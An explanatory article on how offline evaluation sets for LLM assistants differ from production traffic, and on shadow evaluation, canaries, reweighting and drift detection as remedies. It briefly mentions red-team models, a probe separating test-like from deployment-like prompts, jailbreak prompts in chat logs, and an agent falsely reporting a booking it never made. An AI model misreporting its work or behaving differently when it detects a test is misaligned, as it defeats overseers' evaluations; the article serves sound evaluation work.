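# Distribution Shift Between Offline Evaluation Sets and Production Traffic, and Shadow Evaluation as a Remedy

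## What offline evaluation and shadow evaluation are

Offline evaluation means scoring an AI system on a prepared set of inputs, with no live users involved. Developers rely on it to decide whether a chatbot or a coding assistant is ready for release. The score can mislead them, because what people send to the released system may not resemble the prepared inputs. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the mix of inputs or conditions in testing and the mix in use. Shadow evaluation is one remedy, in which developers test on inputs drawn from the live service and run the test alongside it without users noticing.

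### A support assistant and its 500 questions

Suppose an online shop builds a customer-support assistant using a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. The shop gives the model written instructions, a library of help pages, and tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. Engineers call a model that can use tools an agent. Before launch, the support team prepares 500 questions and notes what a good reply to each must contain. The assistant passes 460 of them, or 92%, and the shop opens it to the public.

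Those 500 questions are an evaluation set, a fixed collection of inputs with answers or grading rules that a team assembles before testing a system. The number is about right for a real product. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose full test has roughly 520 questions, and uses 574 past runs of that test.

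Production traffic is everything customers and connected software send to the assistant once the shop opens it ("production" is the engineers' word for the live service). A production run, which many engineers call a trace, is the full record of one use: the customer's messages, the tool calls with their results, and the replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, and a grader who reads only the replies will miss that.

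A short program can check an order number, but support replies have many acceptable wordings, so teams often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs against written criteria. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the assistants at the bank Nubank, lists several known faults of these judges: their scores can depend on the order of the two answers being compared, the length of the answers, whether the judge's own model wrote them, and how the criteria are worded. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends treating a judge's verdict as one more prediction that may be wrong.

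The shop may also want to test how the assistant handles a customer who invents a receipt and argues for a refund over twenty messages. The shop can do this with a red-team model, a language model that writes inputs intended to make the tested system fail. Conversation tests often need a second model to play the customer anyway, and Anthropic uses the same setup for long adversarial conversations.

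### Where evaluation sets come from

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study, examined 20 deployed agents and found that 15 of the teams had no evaluation set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons. Of the other five teams, one wrote its set from scratch with expert answers, and four assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets. The 20 teams volunteered and were mostly in the Americas, so the study cannot establish how common each practice is. It does show the range of sources that teams use, each of which tends to leave something out.

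Questions that staff write reflect the product's own rules and cover only the cases the staff think of. Adding more questions does not necessarily help. *Your Gold Eval Set Has Drifted*, on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that people who refresh a set tend to add items similar to the ones they already have. Anthropic advises writing tasks so clear that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This makes grading reliable, but a team that follows the advice strictly will throw out the muddled requests that real customers send. GitHub met this problem in a tool that decides whether a string in a program is a real password or key. When several similar strings were close together, the model could give a plausible explanation of the wrong one. That failure is easy to miss if each test example contains only one obvious candidate.

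Public benchmarks, which are evaluation sets that anyone can download, cost little and allow comparison between models, but they don't test whether a model knows the shop's returns policy. According to *AlphaEval* (2026), their tasks usually come from completed work and have clear requirements and automatic scoring. Its own 94 tasks, from seven companies, keep the ambiguous specifications of the original work and use grading criteria that change with the business.

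A team without users can have a model generate questions from its documents. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 such questions with 322 that students supplied, for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A generated question might ask in a full sentence which administrative conditions apply to registration for the coming semester, while a student writes "Timetable?". The faculty's documents answered every generated question, because the model had written the questions from them, but no fixed page answered 49% of the students' questions. Generating more questions would not have closed the gap, since a random sample of 165 already touched 93% of the topics in the full set.

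Kucia and Gawlik used their question generator at its default settings, and a generator instructed to write tersely might do better. But other comparisons found similar differences. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that real search queries were shorter than generated ones in a small collection of 82. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that generated questions were more specific and technical than human ones in three of four datasets.

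The last common source is past failures. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which can be found in the bug tracker and the support queue. These cases are realistic, but few users report problems, and those who do tend to report severe ones. A set built from these cases also cannot show prevalence, the share of production runs in which a given failure occurs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise argues that prompts developers select for being difficult or adversarial are poor guides to prevalence.

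### Four ways in which testing and use can differ

The simplest difference is a change in the mix of familiar inputs. In Kucia and Gawlik's comparison, class schedules made up 8.3% of the generated questions and 27.0% of the students' questions, while internships made up 9.7% and 2.2%. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as a topic or a language. If the shop's assistant handles late parcels badly, and late parcels are a tenth of the test but half of the December traffic, its overall score will fall even though its performance on each slice hasn't changed.

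Other inputs are of a kind that nobody tested. Questions about the academic calendar were 7.5% of what the students asked, and the generated set had none. Reweighting the test scores can't correct for this, because there is no score for those questions. Both figures depend on the students' questions, which Kucia and Gawlik collected in a survey of 89 people before launch. These questions stand in for production traffic and may differ from it too.

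Correct answers can also change while the question stays the same. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to find current answers to the questions in five public factual sets whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions no longer matched. Some of the mismatches may be search errors, since a manual check of a sample found about 90% of the search's answers faithful to the evidence. One set from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. Similarly, if the shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, the old test question will still count 30 days as correct and 14 as wrong.

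Finally, the system around the model may differ between the test and production. Nubank's assistants, as Gupta and colleagues describe them, combine the model with instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and a working memory of what the conversation has turned up so far. Giving the model each question with an empty memory and no tools doesn't test that whole system. The effect on scores can be large. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after staff corrected faults in the tasks and grading and ran the model inside less restrictive software. Because the second score reflects both changes, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the software.

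These differences can occur together, and a release can cause them. OpenAI notes that users adapt to what a new model can do, which changes what they send to it.

### Shadow evaluation and its three forms

The candidate is the version a team is considering for release, and the current system is the version users have now. Shadow evaluation, in the broad sense, is evaluation on inputs drawn from production, run alongside the service that users see. It takes three forms.

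In a live shadow run, the team sends a copy of some or all live inputs to the candidate and records outputs that nobody sees or acts on. In AWS's *Create a shadow test*, the production version answers 100% of requests, while the shadow version receives copies of a chosen percentage and returns nothing. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes an early case close to the running example. A system decided when to send customers an automated answer, but the engineers held those answers back and had staff check a sample of the decisions. Within days they knew the system's precision (the share of answers it would have sent that were appropriate) and its recall (the share of suitable occasions it caught). *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes shadow runs for high-risk medical uses because they spare patients the risk.

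In replay, the team gives the candidate recorded inputs from users and grades its new responses. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has the candidate write a new one from the preceding part of the conversation, called the prefix.

To build a labelled production sample, the team takes production runs of the current system and has people or an LLM judge label what went wrong in each. This measures how the assistant is doing now, without needing a candidate system, and the labelled runs can become new test questions.

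Shadow evaluation came from software engineering. Before opening its chat feature to 70 million users, Facebook (2008) ran a "dark launch" in which people's pages contacted the chat servers and simulated sending messages without showing anything on screen. Networking software such as Istio later let engineers mirror real requests to a second version and ignore its responses. AWS then made the technique a standard product for machine-learning models (*Introducing Amazon SageMaker support for shadow testing*, 2022).

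Practitioners use the word "shadow" loosely. The blog tianpan.co uses it for a live parallel run in *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (2026), for replay in *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (2026), and elsewhere for a constantly renewed sample of production inputs that a team runs alongside its fixed set. OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. AWS also recommends shadow tests for hardware changes, where answer quality is not the main concern. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), "shadow mode" means measuring usage against a limit without enforcing it. The "shadow" version in the software project Shadow-canary permanently serves about 1% of real traffic, which most engineers would call a canary.

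### Canary releases and A/B tests

In a canary release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users first and reverses the change if measurements worsen. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares the outcomes. Both methods show users the candidate's output, which shadow evaluation never does.

| Method | Inputs | Whose output users see | What the team measures |
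|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Prepared questions | No users take part | Share of answers that pass |
| Live shadow run | Copies of live inputs | The current system's | Quality, errors and speed of the candidate's hidden outputs |
| Replay | Recorded inputs | The current system's | Quality and failure rates of the candidate's new responses |
| Labelled production sample | Recorded production runs | The current system's | Prevalence of failures in the current system |
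| Canary release | Live inputs from a small share of users | The candidate's, for that share | Signs of breakage, such as failed requests and delays |
| A/B test | Live inputs from randomly assigned users | One version's for each group | User outcomes, such as satisfaction |

A canary reduces the harm from a faulty release but does not eliminate it. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. Giving it 5% of the traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, but the customers in that 5% still get the errors. The chapter describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". The two methods are similar, but teams usually run a canary to find quick signs that something has broken, and an A/B test to find out whether users are better off.

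For its A/B tests, Nubank asks customers right after a conversation how likely they would be to recommend the service, and counts the requests that end without a human agent. Gupta and colleagues warn that these two measures conflict, since an assistant that hands every hard case to staff will score well on satisfaction. In *CARE* (2026), which also concerns customer service, the candidate and the current system serve separate parts of the traffic over the same period. The main measure is user satisfaction, and transfers to staff are secondary because a transfer can be the right result.

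Copying traffic and splitting it also allow different kinds of comparison. AWS's *Validation of models in production* explains that when a team splits traffic, each request goes to only one version, so the team has to compare averages over different customers. A live shadow run produces two answers to the same request, which a grader can compare side by side. However, it can't show whether the customer would have asked again, given up or left satisfied after seeing the hidden answer.

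Teams therefore tend to use the methods in sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, puts offline tests first, followed by stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode and a limited canary. Full release comes only after the team has tested its rollback procedure.

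## Why a score on one set of inputs can mislead about another

A test score is an average over questions, so it depends on which questions the team included. Suppose the shop's 500 questions fall into three slices: 350 about tracking an order, 125 about returns and 25 about disputed refunds. The assistant does well on tracking and badly on disputes. After launch, disputes are far more common than the team expected.

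| Slice | Share of test | Share of production traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| Returns | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| Disputed refunds | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Overall score | 92% | 83% | |

The overall score is p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃, where p is a slice's share and a is the accuracy on it. The test mix gives 66.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 92, and the production mix gives 38 + 27 + 18 = 83, so the change of mix alone lowers the score by nine points.

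The formula also shows that an assistant that scores 90% on every slice will score 90% on any mix of them. How much the overall score changes therefore depends on how much scores vary between slices, as well as on how much the traffic mix changes.

Systems whose accuracy varies across slices can also rank differently on the test and in production. A rival assistant with accuracies of 92%, 88% and 80% on the same three slices would score 90.4% on the test, which is lower than the shop's assistant. In production it would score 87.2%, four points higher than the shop's assistant, so a team that chose by test score would pick the wrong system.

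### Reweighting the test, and what it costs

If every kind of input that customers send also appears in the test, the team can correct the score without writing new questions. It weights each question by its slice's share of production traffic divided by that slice's share of the test. Here the weights are 0.57 for tracking, 1.2 for returns and 6 for disputes, and the weighted average is 83%.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analyzes it for the related problem of fitting a model to a sample whose inputs differ from the population's. If the model's form is wrong, the best weight for an input in large samples is its frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the sample. If the form is right, leaving the data unweighted is best. That exception doesn't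 apply to a test score, because the score is a plain average, and if accuracy varies between slices, the unweighted average will generally differ from the population's.

Weighting the questions makes the result less precise. Each disputed-refund question now counts six times, so a lucky pass or an unlucky failure among those 25 moves the result a lot. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the shop that is 500² ÷ (350 × 0.57² + 125 × 1.2² + 25 × 6²), or about 209, so the 500 weighted questions give roughly as much information as 209 unweighted ones.

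Even that is a little generous, since the rule assumes that results vary equally in all slices, and passes and failures are more mixed among the disputes. A direct calculation puts the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) at about 1.2 points before weighting and 3.1 points after. The 25 dispute questions account for about nine tenths of the variance behind the larger figure. Writing another 125 of them would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points, which is a much better use of the team's time than adding questions about order tracking. (Teams that label production runs use similar weights, borrowed from survey statistics.)

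*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies the same correction to language models. It defines a deployment-weighted score over input profiles, and the method requires that every profile that occurs in deployment could also occur in the test data. Its variance estimate squares the weights, so an item with weight 6 can add 36 times as much variance as an item with weight 1.

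Finding the weights is easy when the team can count slices, but raw text is harder because the team would need to know how probable each message is under both the test and live distributions. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that estimating the two densities separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, because estimating a density is itself hard. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) nevertheless does this, fitting a separate neural density model to the prompts of each of two programming benchmarks. It then uses the ratio of the two densities to predict a language model's score on the new benchmark from its results on the old one.

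All of these methods assume that the test questions within a slice are as hard as the live ones. If the team's test questions about returns each concern one item in its original box, but customers write about half-used gift sets, then 90% is the wrong accuracy for live returns, and changing the slice's weight won't correct it. Finer slices help, but each one contains fewer questions.

### Inputs that no question represents

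Now suppose the shop starts shipping abroad, and a tenth of all messages concern customs charges. The test set has no questions about customs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these messages replace only disputed refunds, so that production is 40% tracking, 30% returns, 20% disputes and 10% customs.

The three tested slices contribute 38 + 27 + 12 = 77 points. The customs messages contribute between 0 points, if the assistant fails them all, and 10, if it passes them all. The score is therefore between 77% and 87%, and the existing test results cannot narrow that range, whether weighted or not.

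The width of the range equals the untested share of traffic. A team can guess that customs questions are about as hard as disputes, which brings the estimate back to 83%, but that figure depends entirely on the guess. Labeling a small sample of real customs messages takes little effort and would replace the guess with a measurement. With 50 graded messages, sampling error in that slice would add at most 0.7 points to the standard error of the overall score, because the slice is a tenth of the traffic.

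### A bound without slices

A team can only slice its data by the labels it has, and a shift may not follow those labels. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) looked for a guarantee that doesn't need slices. Their opening example is a spam filter trained on current users' email that then has to work for a new user. The theory covers classifiers with two possible outputs, so in the shop it would apply to a filter that decides whether to send a message to a human, but not directly to the assistant's written replies.

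Leaving sampling error aside, the bound is:

ε(live) ≤ ε(test) + ½ d(test, live) + λ

The ε terms are the filter's error rates on the two sets of inputs. The term d measures how much the two sets differ, using a chosen family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the test inputs and some fraction of the live inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. The term λ is the smallest sum of test error and live error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large when no classifier in the family does well on both sets, which happens, for instance, when the correct answers have changed.

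Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The filter's live error is at most h*'s live error plus the rate at which the filter and h* disagree on live inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on test inputs by at most ½d. They disagree on a test input only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on test inputs is at most the sum of their test errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

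For example, if the test error is 8%, the largest gap in disagreement is 20 points and λ is 5%, the live error is at most 33%. This is only an upper bound, so the true live error could be 8% or lower. The team also can't compute λ without live labels, which it was hoping to avoid collecting.

Estimating d from m unlabelled inputs on each side adds a further term to the bound for sampling error, 4√((2V ln 2m + ln(2/δ)) / m). V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With V at only 10, m at 1,000 and δ at 5%, the term is about 1.6, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take around 440,000 inputs from each side. For families as flexible as modern neural networks, the bound is mainly useful for identifying what can go wrong.

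### What unlabelled traffic cannot reveal

A shop with a million logged messages and no labels can't, in general, work out its live accuracy from the messages alone, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the live inputs and of the test distribution, including its labels, live accuracy is identifiable only if assumptions about the shift determine how live labels depend on inputs. Without such assumptions, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the live data.

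Suppose the shop has a crude filter that flags any message containing the word "refund" as a complaint. Half the messages in the test set are complaints. The word appears in 90% of the complaints and 30% of the other messages, so the filter is right 80% of the time. In the test set, 60% of messages contain "refund", but in production only 36% do.

One explanation is that the share of messages containing "refund" has changed, but three quarters of messages with the word are still complaints and seven eighths of those without it still aren't. This is called covariate shift, and under it the filter's accuracy rises to 83%. Another explanation is that only 10% of messages are now complaints, down from 50%, while complaints and other messages are worded as before. This is called label shift, and under it accuracy falls to 72%. The unlabelled messages look identical in both cases.

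Labeling thirty of the flagged messages should be enough to tell covariate shift from label shift, because 75% of them are complaints under covariate shift and only 25% are under label shift.

Accuracy estimates made without labels can still be useful when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues propose one based on the model's confidence. They set a confidence threshold so that the fraction of test items above it equals the test accuracy, then predict that live accuracy will equal the fraction of live items above the same threshold. On most of the image and text classification datasets they tried, the estimate was off by between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on average. On four image datasets containing kinds of object absent from training, the better variant of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points. On the hardest of these, an importance-weighting estimate was off by almost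 32. So the methods do worst on new kinds of input, as the customs example would suggest, and a team usually can't tell from the estimate itself that this has happened.

### Detecting a shift, and why an alarm is not a verdict

Checking whether the inputs have changed is a more modest goal and needs no labels. A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. The test is routine for a single number, such as message length, but for text or images the team first has to reduce each input to a few numbers.

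The team can also train a classifier to tell test inputs from live ones. It mixes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and tests it on the other half. If the two sets of inputs are indistinguishable, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. Guessing would get at least 224 out of 400 right (56%) only about once in a hundred attempts. Ben-David and colleagues use the error of a similar classifier to estimate their divergence measure.

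*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these approaches on small images under simulated shifts, including added noise, rotations and missing classes. The best method ran tests on the output probabilities of an existing image classifier. Averaged over all the shifts, it raised an alarm 47% of the time with 100 live samples and 79% with 10,000. The classifier trained to separate the two sets raised one 21% and 67% of the time. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the inputs were harder to detect, which matters for a product where problems often start in one small subset of inputs.

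Some of the alarms were harmless. The researchers split a collection of object photographs by camera angle, with one half of the circle for training and the other half for live use. The tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The tests also detected a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that most people had assumed was split randomly. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference had a negligible effect on accuracy, even though the evidence for it was overwhelming.

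The slice formula explains why. These tests compare only the shares p, but quality also depends on the accuracies a. With enough traffic, even a trivial difference in shares becomes statistically significant, so a test can raise an alarm when the shift barely affects quality. A test on inputs can also miss a change that matters. It would miss the shop's shorter returns window, for example, because customers keep asking the same questions. This is the main limitation of drift alarms in day-to-day monitoring.

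To check whether a shift harms accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the separating classifier is most confident are live, and measuring the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this needed a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as samples. This is a sensible first check, but because the inputs are chosen for being unusual, accuracy on them can't be used to estimate average accuracy.

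For language models, the size of a measured shift has been a poor guide to how much it harms performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They scored the similarity of prompts from different periods, user groups and places on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other, prompts from different user groups 0.61, from different periods 0.54, and from different places 0.05.

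They then trained pairs of small models, one on mismatched prompts and one on prompts from the same source as the test, and had GPT-4o compare their answers. When the mismatch was between time periods, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When it was between user groups, the mismatched model lost 88% and won 2%, although the measured shift was smaller.

That contrast needs some care because, in the comparisons over time, both models could learn from many of the same early months, which probably narrowed the gap between them. The user-group comparisons had no such overlap. The paper's average "loss" of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, and the mismatch is between training and use, not between a test and use. Within the comparisons over time, longer delays went with larger shifts and more losses, so the measure is somewhat informative, but the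 same measured shift doesn't imply the same losses for a different kind of shift.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) tries to reduce the difference between test and live prompts rather than measure its effects. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, to sort prompts into test-like and deployment-like. The probe classified 14.8% of the original benchmark prompts as deployment-like. Targeted rewriting raised this to 26.4%, while random rewriting hardly changed it (15.1%). The probe still classified most of the rewritten prompts as test-like, and a deployment-like classification doesn't prove that a prompt resembles what users send.

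### Shift or a worn-out test?

Overfitting to a reused test set could also cause a fall from 92% to 83%. If the shop's engineers spent months adjusting the assistant's instructions and keeping whatever scored best on the same 500 questions, part of the 92% may be luck. For example, if they try twenty versions that are all truly 92% accurate, with independent errors, the best one will score about 94% on average. Overfitting would show up even if the customers' questions came from exactly the same distribution as the test.

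Researchers worried about this for years with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used for the main image recognition contest of the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original process as closely as they could. They used the same photo site, a similar period and the same instructions to annotators. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set than on the original. For CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, it was 3 to 15 points lower.

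"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" splits the drop in accuracy on its new test sets into three parts: overfitting to the old test, a difference between the old and new image distributions, and sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could explain only about one point. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning on the old test, but it didn't. The ranking of models stayed almost the same, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The paper acknowledges that overfitting could have caused a similar drop for all models, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

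That left a difference in the images as the explanation. Recht and colleagues had tried to match difficulty using selection frequency, the share of annotators who pick an image as an example of its class. When they instead chose the images that annotators picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. All the images had correct labels and came from the same pool, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which ones they chose.

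*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) attributes most of the 11.7-point drop to noise in the selection frequencies, which were measured with only about ten annotators per image. A new photo that scored 80% was more likely to have scored too high by chance than an ImageNet photo with the same score, because the ImageNet photo had already passed an earlier screening. Matching on the noisy score therefore let harder images into the new set. With 40 annotators per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained.

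The best-known case of suspected overfitting was therefore mostly shift, despite careful efforts to match the new test images to the old ones. The result may not carry over to the shop, because 500 questions are far easier to overfit than ImageNet's tens of thousands of test images. The shop can run a similar check by having the same staff write new questions in the same way. Overfitting is the likelier cause if the assistant does worse on these new questions. If its performance drops only on real messages, the cause is more likely to be shift.

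### When the release itself changes the inputs

A new system can also change the production traffic it receives. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces the modern version of this problem to his argument. It adds that some predictions make themselves wrong, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads.

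In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize how a model's predictions can change the data it is used on. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on its predictions. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model should then be judged by its average loss on D(θ), which they call its performative risk.

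The usual response to a changing distribution is to retrain on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. This guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, one with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have. When the conditions fail, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the one the model rates as more likely, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even a model that retraining leaves unchanged need not be the best one available. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the problem as a distribution shift in response to deployment, and suggests that adversarial attacks belong in the same category.

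Perdomo and colleagues also define decoupled risk, the loss of one model on data that another model brings about. Shadow evaluation measures a candidate's decoupled risk, because the current system helped to shape the traffic on which the candidate is tested.

Suppose the shop's candidate raises accuracy on disputed refunds from 60% to 80%. On today's mix of 40% tracking, 30% returns and 30% disputes, it scores 89% overall. After release, customers discover that the assistant can now settle disputes and bring it more of them, so the mix shifts to 30% tracking, 25% returns and 45% disputes. The candidate then scores 87%, even though its accuracy on each slice is unchanged. The team can observe this drop only after the release, once customers have changed what they ask.

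## What usage logs and failure reports show

The shop's traffic is invented. Most companies keep their real traffic private, so researchers mostly rely on a few large logs of chatbot conversations. Developers have also published accounts of releases that went wrong, and in some they identify the tests that the faulty version had passed.

### Four large logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. The researchers collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum used these conversations to measure shifts in prompts.

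*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website that offered 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, or put the same question to two and compare the replies. About half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an early open model, because it was the site's default.

OpenAI and Harvard economists studied a much larger service in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). They drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the abstract, which beSpacific reprints, the economists call the sample representative. They classified the messages with software to protect users' privacy.

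The Anthropic Economic Index tracks the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and uses Claude to sort the conversations. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each used a single week. The data cover ordinary chats, Cowork (an agent for office work), Claude Code (an agent for programming) and requests from other companies' software.

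### What people ask about

What people ask chatbots for differs widely across the four logs. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found that most questions concerned coding and software. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, 6.7% were about coding and 61.9% were requests for creative writing or other assistance. National Review reports that programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study.

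Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Zheng and colleagues dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, then grouped similar ones. Those limits would exclude the Warsaw student's "Timetable?" and most messages with a long document pasted in. They also noticed batches of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted, and warned that their topic shares might not match real use.

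But the users probably differed too. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both public logs, found a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A team that tests on "real user prompts" from either log is using prompts from only one website's visitors.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the largest categories of use were practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%, up from 14%) and writing (24%, down from 36%). By the slice formula, an assistant that scores 20 points lower on seeking information than on everything else would lose two points overall from the growth of that category alone.

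In Claude's chats and Cowork sessions, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Use also spread over more kinds of task. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude's website in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to NeuronFeed. A fixed set of questions about the most popular tasks would therefore have covered less of the traffic in February than in November.

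The mix also changes from day to day. The share of personal conversations on Claude rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic (2026) drew the sample for its March edition from 5 to 12 February, which includes a weekend but no tax deadline. A shop that builds its test set from one week of messages could similarly miss its Christmas returns.

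### Length, follow-ups and missing context

Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with several other collections of prompts. Two of these, Dolly and Alpaca, are training sets rather than tests, but their prompts come from experts and a language model, sources that test builders also use. Lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, which are usually a little shorter than an English word.

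| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Mean prompt length | Mean exchanges per conversation | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 tokens | 2.5 | 68 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for trying out models | 70 tokens | 2.0 | 65 |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 tokens | 1.0 | 1 |
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 tokens | 1.0 | 1 |

In Kucia and Gawlik's university chatbot, real questions were shorter than generated ones. WildChat's prompts are on average much longer than Alpaca's, so real prompts are not always short. The standard deviation of WildChat's prompt lengths is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean, which implies that a few very long messages raise the average. A test set containing only medium-length questions leaves out both very short and very long prompts.

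English accounted for 53% of the messages in WildChat, followed by Chinese at 13% and Russian at 12%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, English accounted for 78%. About 41% of WildChat conversations had more than one exchange, and 3.7% had more than ten.

Users send follow-ups partly because they leave things out. Zhao and colleagues read examples and found that users often don't make clear what they want, and that many switch languages or change the subject partway through. One prompt was "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". The writer might want a price, a checklist or advice against buying it. A test builder who keeps only questions that two experts would answer the same way would have to discard this prompt, although a good assistant could ask what the person wants to know. Zhao and colleagues did not count such prompts, so WildChat shows that they are easy to find but not what share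 of prompts they make up.

The number of exchanges also depends on the product, even when the requests are similar. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt. A single-prompt test of blog writing would fit Claude Code fairly well but leave out most of what happens in chat.

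### What the public logs leave out

People chose to use these free services, so they are not a random sample of chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users were probably connected to the IT industry, because of where they hosted the service, and that links on Reddit brought in particular communities. They suspected this would produce extra coding questions, but coding made up 6.7% of their sample. It is therefore hard to tell even the direction of the bias from a guess about who the users were.

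Anonymity probably attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, and both flagged 3.7%. Some of this comes from a few very active people. Only 211 users sent one jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, a total of 3,903 times.

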